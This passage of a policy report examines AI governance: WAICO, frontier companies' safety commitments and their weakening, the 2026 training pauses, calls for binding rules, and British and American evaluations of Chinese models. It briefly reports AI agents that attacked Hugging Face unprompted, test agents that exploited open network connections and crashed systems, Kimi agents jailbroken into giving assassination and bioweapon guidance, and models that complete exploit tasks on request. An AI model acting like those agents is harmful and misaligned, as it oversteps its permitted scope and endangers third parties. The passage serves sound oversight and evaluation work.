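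For now, a government can sign almost all of these agreements because few of them restrict what it can do. Kazakhstan's position would become harder if they began to impose real obligations. For example, the United States might ask its partners to keep Chinese equipment out of certain data centres, or WAICO might adopt technical standards that conflict with American ones.

### A rival to the United Nations

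China Economic Review, citing the Chinese business publication Caixin, described WAICO as part of a push to shape technology governance "outside the United Nations system". Tanner and colleagues similarly write that China aspires to build an alternative institutional structure. The first description is legally correct, because WAICO is an independent organisation, not a UN agency.

China replies that WAICO supports the UN. The agreement refers to the UN Charter, and Klerk.ru describes the UN as the central platform for WAICO's work. António Guterres attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative. He told the conference that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI and that every nation needed a say. His presence makes it hard to portray the project as hostile to the UN, although his speech does not commit the UN's members to anything.

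An organisation outside the UN can work closely with it. The IAEA, for example, has its own statute and members but reports to the General Assembly. WAICO's members plan only to explore cooperation with the UN and other international bodies, according to Xinhua. WAICO would help with the shortage of money that Zambia complained about in November if it trained officials who then took part in the Global Dialogue, but the UN's meetings would matter less if WAICO's members settled their positions in Shanghai first.

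### Chinese influence over the organisation

China proposed WAICO, hosts it and is offering most of the practical help announced so far. It is also the agreement's depositary, a mainly clerical role that involves keeping the official record of who has joined. Foreign minister Wang Yi told his Pakistani counterpart that China had worked with "like-minded countries" to set up the organisation, as 吳 reported in *中國成立世界人工智能合作組織29國參與 促進AI國際合作全球治理*. That phrase fits poorly with the idea of a body for all humanity.

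Other members have their own reasons for taking part. Dmitry Grigorenko, a Russian deputy prime minister, said membership would help promote Russian AI products abroad, according to the news agency Interfax (2026). Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and South Africa all have important relations with Western governments and are unlikely to take instructions from Beijing.

Chinese officials also point to the principle that members are equal and respect one another's sovereignty. There is a little evidence that members act independently. When the UN committee voted on Russia's draft resolution in November, China supported it and Zambia abstained. But one abstention on a non-binding text doesn't prove much, and formal equality would mean less if China paid most of the budget and chose the senior staff. The voting rule, the first budget and the choice of a secretary-general will be better evidence than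 either side's description.

### Whether WAICO can make AI safer

The objection about safety is harder to answer. A WAICO supporter can say that poorer countries need expertise before they can enforce anything, and that harmonised technical standards might later include tests for dangerous capabilities. Xi told the Shanghai conference that China would improve its laws, standards and ethical guidelines to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable", so he at least accepts the aim. China's planning agency also released an action plan for AI cooperation at the conference, with security governance as one of its eight areas.

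Even then, WAICO would have no power to examine a model or delay its release. Most of its members have no frontier developer, and the United States, where most of the leading companies are, is not a member. Any rule WAICO made for frontier models would therefore apply mainly to Chinese companies. Beijing could start using the organisation, without American agreement, to show other countries how it tests Chinese frontier models and what it does when one proves dangerous.

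## Whether companies keep the safety promises they make to governments

All four approaches depend on company promises to some degree. Companies have been making such promises to governments since 2023, long enough to compare some of them with what the companies later did.

### What the companies promised in Seoul

The Seoul commitments are the best test because they are fairly detailed and came with a deadline. The text that the UK government announced has eight numbered clauses, in which the companies promise to:

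- assess a frontier model's risks before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training (clause I);
- set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, with input from trusted outsiders such as their home governments (II);
- explain how they will keep risks below those thresholds (III);
- set out what they will do if a model reaches a threshold, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they can't reduce the risk enough (IV);
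- keep improving their methods, and give people the responsibility and resources to apply them (V and VI);
- publish how they are doing all this, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information, and explain what part outsiders play (VII and VIII).

The companies' safety frameworks were due before the Paris summit of February 2025. The companies could change their approach afterwards, but promised to publish any changes and explain them.

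The deadline is the easiest part to check. Four companies had a framework by September 2024, according to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024). METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) records 12 by March 2025, a month after the deadline, and METR still counted 12 that December.

That leaves eight of the 20 signatories, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, June 2026). Some other counts give six because they leave out IBM, which summarised its existing AI governance, and Samsung, which published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* places these two between the companies that published a policy and the six that published nothing: Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates, and the three Chinese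 signatories. These counts describe the position in December 2025, so they would miss any company that published in 2026.

Most of the leading American developers kept their promises, at least on paper. Mistral's absence is the most awkward because it is Europe's best-known developer and was in the first group to sign.

### How good the frameworks are

A company can meet the deadline with a document that contains very little. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) rated all 12 frameworks for SaferAI, a group that assesses how AI companies manage risk. They used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, covering risk identification, analysis, treatment and governance, with each area weighted equally. They scored each framework on every criterion from 0 per cent, for no mention, to 100 per cent. Two researchers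 scored the documents and two others checked the scores for consistency.

The median score was 18 per cent. A company could have scored 54 per cent, three times the median, by copying the best passage from any rival on each criterion. The table shows the scores and which frameworks, by METR's December 2025 count, include conditions for halting deployment or development.

| Company | SaferAI score | Halting deployment | Halting development |
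|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | 33% | Yes | Yes |
| G42 | 24% | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | 21% | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | 18% | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | 18% | Yes | |
| xAI | 16% | Yes | |
| NVIDIA | 16% | | Yes |
| Magic | 11% | | Yes |
| Naver | 10% | Yes | |
| Cohere | 8% | | |

SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company, which then received the third-highest score. The researchers disclose this, but it is still a reason to treat the score with caution. They also acknowledge that their standard is aspirational, because the nuclear and aviation industries had decades to develop their methods.

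In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) argued that critics should not judge early frameworks by that standard. He compared them to the first version of a software product, released to find out what is wrong with it. He thought lack of rigour mattered less than how often companies revise the frameworks and whether they settle the questions they left open. This is a reasonable defence of a low score in 2024, but it becomes weaker if later versions are vaguer than the first.

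### The record, clause by clause

**Risk assessment.** METR found that nine of the 12 frameworks give some indication of when or how often the company will test its models. SaferAI graded more strictly, giving seven companies 10 per cent or less on whether they commit to a regular schedule. Naver, a South Korean company, made one of the clearer commitments, which was to test every three months, or sooner if a model's performance rises sixfold. No company described a process for finding kinds of risk it had not already listed, and none promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

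The Seoul text says it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. Nine frameworks contain capability thresholds, according to METR, but many of these thresholds are too vague for an outsider to apply. Several refer to "meaningful uplift", or significant help to someone building a weapon, without saying how much help is significant. OpenAI was more precise about AI that improves itself. One of its thresholds is a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. The companies had promised to define their thresholds with input from trusted outsiders, but almost none described seeking outside guidance on how much risk is acceptable.

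The companies' documents differ most on security. Amazon spent nearly three pages describing its measures, including its encryption standards, while xAI and Naver gave no details. Measures against loss of control scored lowest, with a median of 6 per cent. Companies mostly described research they hoped to do, which may be honest, because nobody has a proven method yet.

Companies would lose the most by keeping their promise to halt development and deployment. As the table shows, only six of the 12 frameworks had conditions for halting both, so only six of the 20 signatories had put the whole promise into a framework. SaferAI gave no company more than 50 per cent for its wording of this promise. OpenAI undertook to halt further development if a model reached its "critical" level without sufficient safeguards. Meta would stop only if its model "uniquely" enabled a catastrophe, so a model no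 more dangerous than a competitor's would not count. xAI wrote that it "may" temporarily shut down a system.

**Accountability.** Only Anthropic described in detail the role of a senior executive responsible for carrying out its policy. Seven of the 12 companies did not mention internal audits of AI risk. G42 promised a yearly external audit. Anthropic promised an outside review about once a year, but only of whether it had followed its procedures. At OpenAI, a board committee can examine decisions and the board can reverse them. At most companies, the chief executive or other senior managers make the final decisions.

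Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI made the strongest promises to publish information about risk. But xAI, which had promised to share its evaluations, released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers normally report test results.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached in Europe and the United States. The institute wrote that these frameworks still had "weak teeth" because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clarity about who makes decisions. The institute campaigns for stricter rules, so it isn't neutral, but it agrees with SaferAI on these points.

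The index graded nine companies, including some that never signed in Seoul, on their conduct as well as their documents. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reported that Anthropic came first with a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. These three companies are based in the United States, China and Europe respectively, so poor practice is not confined to one region. Mistral came last even though it is based in the EU, where the AI Act applies.

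### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, seven American companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, including outside testing, sharing information and protecting model weights. Other companies joined later. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI but left these commitments in place.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and applies them to 16 companies. A company scored a point if the researchers found evidence in its own publications, up to the end of 2024, that it had done what the question described. The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, and Apple, which had joined only in July 2024, scored lowest, with 13 per cent.

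Protection of model weights was by far the weakest area, with an average score of 17 per cent. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero. Companies have good reason not to publish the details of their security. The low scores also partly reflect the fact that the White House wrote the same commitments for every company, even though some of the 11, such as Salesforce and Palantir, mostly don't develop their own models.

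Wang and colleagues found that the six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores. This might mean that they took more care, or that large companies publish more, since the method gives credit for anything a company has put in writing.

Wang and colleagues looked for any public evidence of an action, while SaferAI assessed how fully a written policy met a demanding standard. The average of 53 per cent therefore does not show that companies kept their promises to the White House better than those they made in Seoul.

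### What a published document can show

A company's safety framework is evidence of which commitments it is willing to be held to. If the framework contains no threshold, nobody can accuse the company of ignoring one. A framework can also give employees, journalists and regulators something specific to ask about. The missing evaluation report for Grok 4 counts as a broken promise only because xAI had committed to one in writing.

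The document shows much less about what happens inside the company. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underrated companies that do more than they publish and overrated those that do less. They also scored whether a process existed, not how good it was. A company could earn marks for a threshold set too high to catch a dangerous model, or for hiring an auditor without the expertise to find problems.

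Wang and colleagues could rarely tell whether a company had changed its behaviour because of its commitments to the White House or would have done the same without them. They recommend that future commitments require each company to report publicly on what it did, perhaps after six months. The White House had not asked for such a report or created a way to monitor progress.

Legal duties can also affect what companies write. California now fines large developers that breach their own frameworks, so a lawyer might advise promising less. In December 2025, Anthropic published a compliance framework separate from its existing voluntary policy. The commentator Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, took this as evidence that a company will write one document for the law and another "for real". SaferAI had rated the voluntary policy because it was more comprehensive.

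### How promises change under competition

The signatories had agreed to give reasons when they changed their approach. Stelling and colleagues compared successive versions of two companies' approaches and found changes that weakened the promises without a clear justification.

In a draft safety policy from February 2025, xAI promised to have outsiders test its safeguards and to notify law enforcement "immediately" in certain cases. By August, it wrote only that it "may" do these things, and it had removed the draft's specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July, had already exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking ability.

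Google DeepMind defined one threshold in its safety framework as roughly doubling the pace of AI progress seen between 2020 and 2024. The next version changed this to a substantial acceleration from "historical rates". It also added a provision letting the company consider how much its model would add to the risk competitors had already created.

Neither change proves that the companies became less careful in practice, since they may have kept stricter rules internally. But outsiders can no longer tell, and the loss of detail doesn't seem like the kind of learning Karnofsky had in mind.

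Anthropic's change was more open and more important. It had published the first safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and described it as a "public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. In version 3.0, which METR's *Published company policies* dates to February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development unilaterally if its safety measures were inadequate.

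Anthropic's reason, according to Zhang and colleagues, was that safety is a collective action problem, in which a developer that stops alone loses ground to its rivals. By this reasoning, if Anthropic paused, less careful companies would build dangerous models first.

An earlier version of Anthropic's policy already allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor had built an equally dangerous model without them, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI have similar provisions. Each is understandable for a single company, but if every company measures itself against the others, one that lowers its standards makes it easier for the rest to follow. The Frontier Model Forum has replied that fixed thresholds would put careful developers at a disadvantage.

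Anthropic kept the promise to explain itself by publishing extensive reasoning with the new version. Its decision is harder to reconcile with clause IV of the Seoul commitments, which contains no exception for competitors' actions. Anthropic could answer that the same text allows each company's approach to evolve. On that reading, a signatory can drop the strongest promise in the document as long as it publishes its reasons.

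METR's policy director worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment when anyone felt obliged to act. Like Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause, according to safety index reviewers cited in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). All four are among the six companies that had conditions for halting both deployment and development.

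### The pauses of 2026

Yet two companies paused or delayed training in 2026, although no law required them to. OpenAI paused some of its training in the summer and autumn, after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company needed the time to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend.

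Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an account hostile to Amodei, reports that Anthropic put general releases of new frontier models on hold until it was better at detecting misuse. Anthropic also reportedly barred any new model that advances the frontier from helping to develop future models for 14 days, except in safety work. Amodei said that no incident had caused the training delay, and that the company would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

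A six-week delay is a real disadvantage in an industry where, by Amodei's estimate, the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. The delay is therefore good evidence that a company will sometimes give up a commercial advantage for safety.

The pause is weaker evidence that companies keep their promises. The Seoul commitments were supposed to rely on thresholds fixed in advance, but Anthropic did not say that a model had crossed one. It chose the reason for the pause, its length and the conditions for resuming, and outsiders had no agreed standard for judging whether it had resumed too early. A government that planned around such restraint would be relying on the judgement of whoever runs the company at the time.

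In a newer promise, made in September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators permanent, "employee-like" access to check whether it was following its own safety practices. Sam Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI. By early December, Zvi judged that both companies were letting evaluators in but not giving them the full access they had promised, partly to protect trade secrets. His criticism carries some weight because he supports the idea and called the original commitment excellent. However, neither company had set a deadline for providing full access.

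### Why company leaders ask for binding rules

Anthropic gave a collective action problem as a reason for weakening its promise, but that problem is also an argument for a law that binds every developer.

Amodei made a version of this case on 12 September 2026 in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He said he had changed his mind because AI was starting to help build its own successors and because OpenAI's agents had carried out attacks nobody had asked for. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes his plan. Companies would first admit embedded evaluators. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, their governments would seek an agreement with other governments, including authoritarian ones. He thought an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce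 the danger.

Amodei expected companies to begin slowing down voluntarily because laws take time. But competitors who agree to slow down together may break competition law, which generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce. Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. In November, the lawyers Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026) addressed the risks for companies in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*. A government could remove the obstacle by permitting such agreements or imposing the limits itself.

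By 30 November, Amodei was asking Congress for legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* lists his five proposals:

- mandatory risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally;
- independent testing, with government power to block an unsafe model;
- embedded evaluators in every frontier company;
- a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help to develop its successor;
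- safety thresholds that a company must meet before advancing further.

The proposed wait is at least four times as long as the 14 days Anthropic imposes on itself. That difference fits his argument that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law," since a longer wait would hurt the company less if its rivals had to observe it too.

*AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that other leaders spoke on the same day. Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, and for developers to prove their safeguards before each further step. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed Andy Burnham's proposal for a global pact based on human control. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI business, said in an interview that week that there was "no path forward without regulation".

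Staff also put pressure on the companies. Many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believed their most powerful internal models were no longer safe to release, and some wanted to stop training new ones. The change was considerable for OpenAI, which *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025) had criticised in June 2025 for proposing that any federal requirements be entirely voluntary.

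### The charge of regulatory capture

Critics suspect that the leading companies want rules that would protect them from competition. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry shapes its own regulation to serve its interests. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, applied the term to Amodei's plan. He argued that audits and assessments are fixed costs that a large company with one family of models can absorb but a small company with many customised models can't.

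Sacks's objection about costs is strongest against a law that covers every company. Amodei's proposals are for frontier models, and a law with a high enough threshold would exempt a start-up that adapts a small model for a hospital or a bank. VandeHei and Allen mention a different reply, that small models are dangerous too, especially open-weight ones. That may be true, but it makes the objection harder to answer because it is a reason to regulate the companies Sacks wants to protect. Part of his objection would also apply to a law with a high threshold, since a new company trying to reach the frontier would face costs that Anthropic and OpenAI did not face when they were small.

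Brennan and colleagues warned of another kind of capture, in which industry would support a weak federal law to displace stronger state laws. They compared this to Washington state, where Microsoft backed a facial recognition law with optional audits while campaigners wanted to ban police use. Amodei has since answered much of this objection. He wants a federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed in most areas, and he says that complying with it should not protect a company from being sued for harm it carelessly causes. A company that only wanted legal protection would be unlikely to ask for those terms, though Congress may not adopt them.

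Anthropic may also have had a financial motive. It was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei published his first essay, and warnings about a product's power can also advertise it. Alberto mentions this reading in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* but prefers to judge the proposal on its merits. That seems right, because a rule requiring outside audits would have the same effect whatever its sponsor hoped to gain.

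Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, and Senator Bernie Sanders think the proposals are too weak and have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. Amodei opposes stopping AI development entirely because he thinks that authoritarian states might take the lead, that AI offers great benefits, and that it can be built safely. He wrote that if Anthropic came to believe AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". Zvi objected that Amodei does not explain how the company would find out it was wrong, or why anyone should expect it to stop if it did.

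## What Chinese developers have promised and what they do

One of Amodei's objections to stopping AI development assumes that Chinese developers would carry on while American ones waited. Chinese developers have made safety promises too, mostly in a text written in China, but they publish little about how they keep them. Many of their best models are open-weight, though, so foreign governments can download and test them without asking the developers.

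### The Chinese commitments beside the Seoul commitments

Seventeen companies signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) in December 2024. The alliance is an industry consortium guided by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The signatories include Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance's cloud business, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent, and the state-owned telecom operators China Mobile and China Telecom.

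The companies promise to set up safety teams under a responsible leader and to test models before releasing or updating them, including by red-teaming, in which specialists attack a model to find its weaknesses. They also promise to protect data, secure the systems their models run on, tell the public what the models can and can't do, and pursue research on frontier risks. In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, Singer (2025) found that the wording closely matches the Seoul text and is identical in places, so he thinks that text directly inspired it.

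| | Seoul commitments | Chinese commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training | Before a release or update |
| Intolerable risk | Thresholds fixed in advance | "Realistic safety risk baselines", left undefined |
| If the risk stays too high | Do not develop or deploy the model | No promise to stop |
| Publication | A safety framework by February 2025 | Safety measures and model limitations, with no deadline |
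| Open-weight models | No specific clause | "Appropriate safety measures" |
| Data and infrastructure | Less detail | Encryption, access controls and regular penetration tests |

A "baseline" could serve as a threshold if a company said which test result would cross it and what would happen next, but the Chinese text doesn't call for either. Its clause on testing large models also focuses mainly on reasoning, decision-making and performance in fields such as healthcare, finance and law. A company could satisfy that clause by checking that its medical chatbot is reliable, without testing whether the model would help someone make a pathogen.

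Singer suggests that Beijing wanted to show it was embracing AI after an earlier crackdown on technology companies, and that red lines would have looked too restrictive. His explanation is plausible, but it is an inference about motives. He also notes that the organisers of the Seoul commitments had approached Chinese companies before the summit, so those that declined to sign knew about the commitments beforehand.

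Three companies have signed both texts. Zhipu (now Z.ai) signed in Seoul, and MiniMax and 01.AI joined later. MLex (2025) reported the additional Chinese names when the UK government updated its list three days before the Paris summit. Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent signed only the Chinese text. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, and Xiaomi are on neither the Seoul list nor the first Chinese one.

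Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI are the only Chinese developers to have promised foreign governments that they would halt a model whose risks they couldn't reduce. None of the three has published a framework, so it would be hard to show that one of them had broken the promise.

The alliance updated its commitments slightly in July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The new version calls on companies to assess more carefully how people might abuse AI "in frontier fields" and in "high-risk scenarios", which Zhang and colleagues read as a possible reference to catastrophic misuse. They report that five companies signed it that had not signed the first version. The update may be more a plan for further work than a second set of promises. The passages they quote do not define a dangerous capability and include no guidance for a company that finds one.

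### A Chinese framework with red lines

Chinese researchers have written the kind of thresholds that the companies left out. In the same month, the non-profit Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI released a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with detailed thresholds for cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control. They hoped developers of general-purpose models would adopt it.

The framework has three tiers of risk. A yellow line is an early warning, and a developer whose model approaches one should add protection and oversight before going further. A red line marks an unacceptable risk, and crossing it can lead to limits on further development or public release. Before training, developers are supposed to predict what a model will be able to do, based on how capabilities have grown with size and computing power. They then test the model before deployment and monitor it afterwards.

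For example, one of the framework's red lines is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". To assess how close a model is to crossing this line, the framework prescribes tests that include WMDP-Bio, which uses multiple-choice questions as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, and LAB-Bench, which covers practical research skills such as interpreting data and planning laboratory procedures.

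Suppose a new model does much better than its predecessor on both. The developer would have reason to treat it as near a yellow line, although the scores alone would not prove that a beginner could now make a pathogen, because answering questions about laboratory work is easier than doing it. The developer would then strengthen the safeguards, add oversight, and look for better evidence, perhaps by comparing how far people get with and without the model. If that evidence showed that the model lowered the barriers, the model would have crossed the red line, and the developer might have to keep it from the public or stop developing it.

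The framework is weakest at the step from a score to a judgement. "Lowering barriers" is as vague as the "meaningful uplift" in American companies' frameworks. Crossing the line "can" trigger the consequence but does not have to, and no developer is required to adopt the framework.

The Shanghai laboratory has tested models for frontier risks itself. According to a commentary that Zhang and colleagues cite, its evaluations show "closer convergence" with American and British ones and use some of the same methods. This is good evidence about Chinese researchers, but weaker evidence about what Alibaba or DeepSeek do before a launch.

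Official bodies have begun similar work. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, reported in November 2025 on 15 code-generating models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family, and rated two as high risk. It was concerned partly with how often people without professional skills could get a model to write complete attack code, which is close to what Western testers mean by uplift. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reported last July that the authorities had started building their own benchmark, though he mentions more ordinary concerns, such as data leaks and made-up answers.

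### The China AI Safety and Development Association

Chinese institutions launched the association, their counterpart to the foreign safety institutes, on the sidelines of the Paris summit. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) gives the fullest account of it, drawing on dozens of interviews.

They trace the association to a group of well-connected experts who had worried about catastrophic risk for years and wanted a way to take part in the international discussion that followed Bletchley. The group included Andrew Yao; Fu Ying, a former deputy foreign minister; and Xue Lan, a professor who advises China's cabinet. Tsinghua University is at the centre of it, and the listed phone number and address are both there. The association's other members include the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence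 and CAICT.

The China Center for Information Industry Development is harder to explain as a member because it promotes industry and has little record in AI safety. Singer and colleagues suggest it may provide administrative support, or may be there to speak for development and balance the people who care most about safety.

As of June 2025, the association's main job was to represent China in talks with other countries' institutes and to advise the government. It appeared to have no role in testing models, although several of its members test them. Its main difference from the British and American institutes is that they are government bodies with their own testers. Like the association, the Canadian, French and Indian institutes were built out of existing organisations. The association stands out among the newer bodies because it concentrates on catastrophic risk.

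Its authority is uncertain. Its leaders say they have the government's support. Singer and colleagues found this credible but couldn't establish what the relationship was. They suspected that the government cared more about taking part in international discussions than about the risks. The arrangement also lets the government avoid choosing one institution to be in charge.

One proposed early test of the association's influence at home was the Shanghai conference of July 2025. The result was mildly encouraging. The industry alliance's revised commitments came out at a session the association had convened, so it could at least bring companies together around a text. That is still far short of being able to examine their models. If the Network of safety institutes ever invited China to join its testing exercises, one of the association's members would probably do the work.

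### What the companies publish

In December 2025, METR credited 12 companies with a safety framework, and none of them was Chinese. Zhang and colleagues report that Concordia AI surveyed 13 Chinese developers and found that only three had published the results of risk evaluations.

The research firm SemiAnalysis has since done a much larger count, which The Indian Express reported in October 2026 in *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. The count covered 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine companies: Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun, Tencent and Zhipu. The researchers could match published safety results to only 31 of the models, and only nine had a result by launch day.

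These figures make the companies look worse than they probably are. SemiAnalysis counted each version of a model separately and did not apply the main model's results to its smaller versions, as the Arabic news site Arab48 explained. A company that tested only its main model and then released ten smaller versions would score one out of 11. The count also starts in 2021, when few developers anywhere published such tests, and includes no American figure for comparison. SemiAnalysis warned against ranking the companies by their percentages and against assuming that unpublished tests never took place.

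It also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests of dangerous capabilities in all three of the areas that worry governments most: cyberattacks, biology and loss of control. This finding is harder to explain away, but it does not cover Xiaomi.

The companies describe their safety work in general terms. Mint's *As US giants OpenAI and Anthropic warn about risks* reports that DeepSeek says it runs safety assessments and red-teaming throughout development, and that it advises customers who use its models as agents to limit the agents' permissions and require human approval for important actions. Alibaba and Tencent have published principles. Moonshot began a review after researchers got its Kimi agents to explain how to carry out assassinations and produce biological weapons. The review was a sensible response, but outsiders found the problem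 when the models were already in use.

DeepSeek has reportedly gone further in private, testing its models for frontier risks, including whether they could copy themselves or carry out cyberattacks, without publishing the results. If the report is right, at least one leading Chinese developer takes these risks seriously enough to spend money on testing for them and has people who can do the tests. But without published results, readers can't tell whether the models passed comfortably or the company found something alarming and released them anyway. Other developers can't learn from the methods either.

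Chinese companies may also have less freedom to publish. Zhipu used to publish a list of software vulnerabilities found by its GLM-5.3 model, which it said included only flaws that were already public. Colville reports in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that the list has disappeared from Zhipu's website, which now says that future findings will go through state databases. Vulnerabilities need careful handling for security reasons, and Western companies also delay such disclosures. Still, the episode suggests that a Chinese developer's openness depends partly on officials.

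Colville also read the technical papers of Chinese laboratories for signs of misbehaving agents. The papers describe agents that exploited network connections left open in their test environments, and some that crashed internal systems. None describes an agent that broke out of a properly secured environment or harmed an outside organisation, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face. Either nothing comparable has happened in China or nobody has publicly disclosed it. Companies there have to report serious incidents to the authorities but not to the public.

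Private testing also happens outside China. A former American diplomat wrote in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 model within a week of its release in January 2025, but that the results stayed inside the Commerce Department for months because its leaders couldn't decide what to do. He added that Britain's institute had published only on American systems until 2026. The public therefore had little evidence about Chinese models from either China or the West for most of the time those models were catching up.

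### What British and American testers found

Two assessments from July 2026 give the most detail. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) examines a model that Zhipu released in June. The American institute downloaded the weights and ran the model on its own servers. It first reproduced some of Zhipu's published scores to check that it had set the model up properly.

CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with overall abilities similar to those of an OpenAI model from December 2025. Zhipu had placed it between two much newer Anthropic models on coding, but it scored well below even Anthropic's older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's own software test, which it could not have seen in training. Zhipu had published no results on hacking ability, safeguards or resistance to hijacking, so the American government was the first to report on them.

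The results on safeguards were mixed:

- When CAISI asked for help with 30 plainly malicious hacking tasks, the model refused most of them, even when testers used publicly known jailbreaks.
- On ten tasks that involved developing a working exploit, with no stated bad purpose, it never refused.
- It answered sensitive biological questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models in the test, though less often than other Chinese models.
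- None of 31 public attacks managed to hijack it when it was working as an agent with email and documents.

A would-be attacker could therefore get help by leaving out the motive. In the biological tests, CAISI measured whether the model answered and in how much detail, but did not check whether the answers were right, so the results do not show that GLM-5.2 has reached the Shanghai framework's red line, or even its yellow one.

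The comparison with American models also needs care, because CAISI tested those models with all the filters their developers put around the public versions, but tested GLM-5.2 without any filters Zhipu may add to its own service. CAISI says results on that service might differ. The test is therefore an unfair comparison of the companies' products, but it is about right for comparing what a determined user can get, since anyone who downloads GLM-5.2 gets it without the filters. CAISI notes that such a user can also remove the refusals built into the model.

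The second assessment, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), came out on 23 July, a week after Moonshot launched Kimi K3 and before it released the weights. The two institutes used ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 real flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, against 24 per cent for GLM-5.2. It never managed to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious result, which the best American models achieved on about 20 of the 41 flaws.

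They also tested it in "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines where an attacker has to complete 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it could attack a small, poorly defended company on its own if someone gave it access to the network and told it to attack. A real target would usually be harder, because the simulation has no defenders and was deliberately built with a route to the goal.

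Moonshot then released the weights under a custom licence, TechInformed reported. The release can't be called a broken promise, since Moonshot is not among the companies known to have made one, and on these tests the model was far less capable than American models already on sale. Moonshot seems to have tried to limit the danger in its later work. Colville reports in *Closing in on Mythos 5* that the company removed dangerous hacking material from a model's training data, and that the model still came within a few points of Anthropic's Mythos 5 on one important benchmark. If that result holds up on other tests, removing data is a weak safeguard against hacking, perhaps because the skill comes from general coding ability.

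### Why open weights make the gap matter

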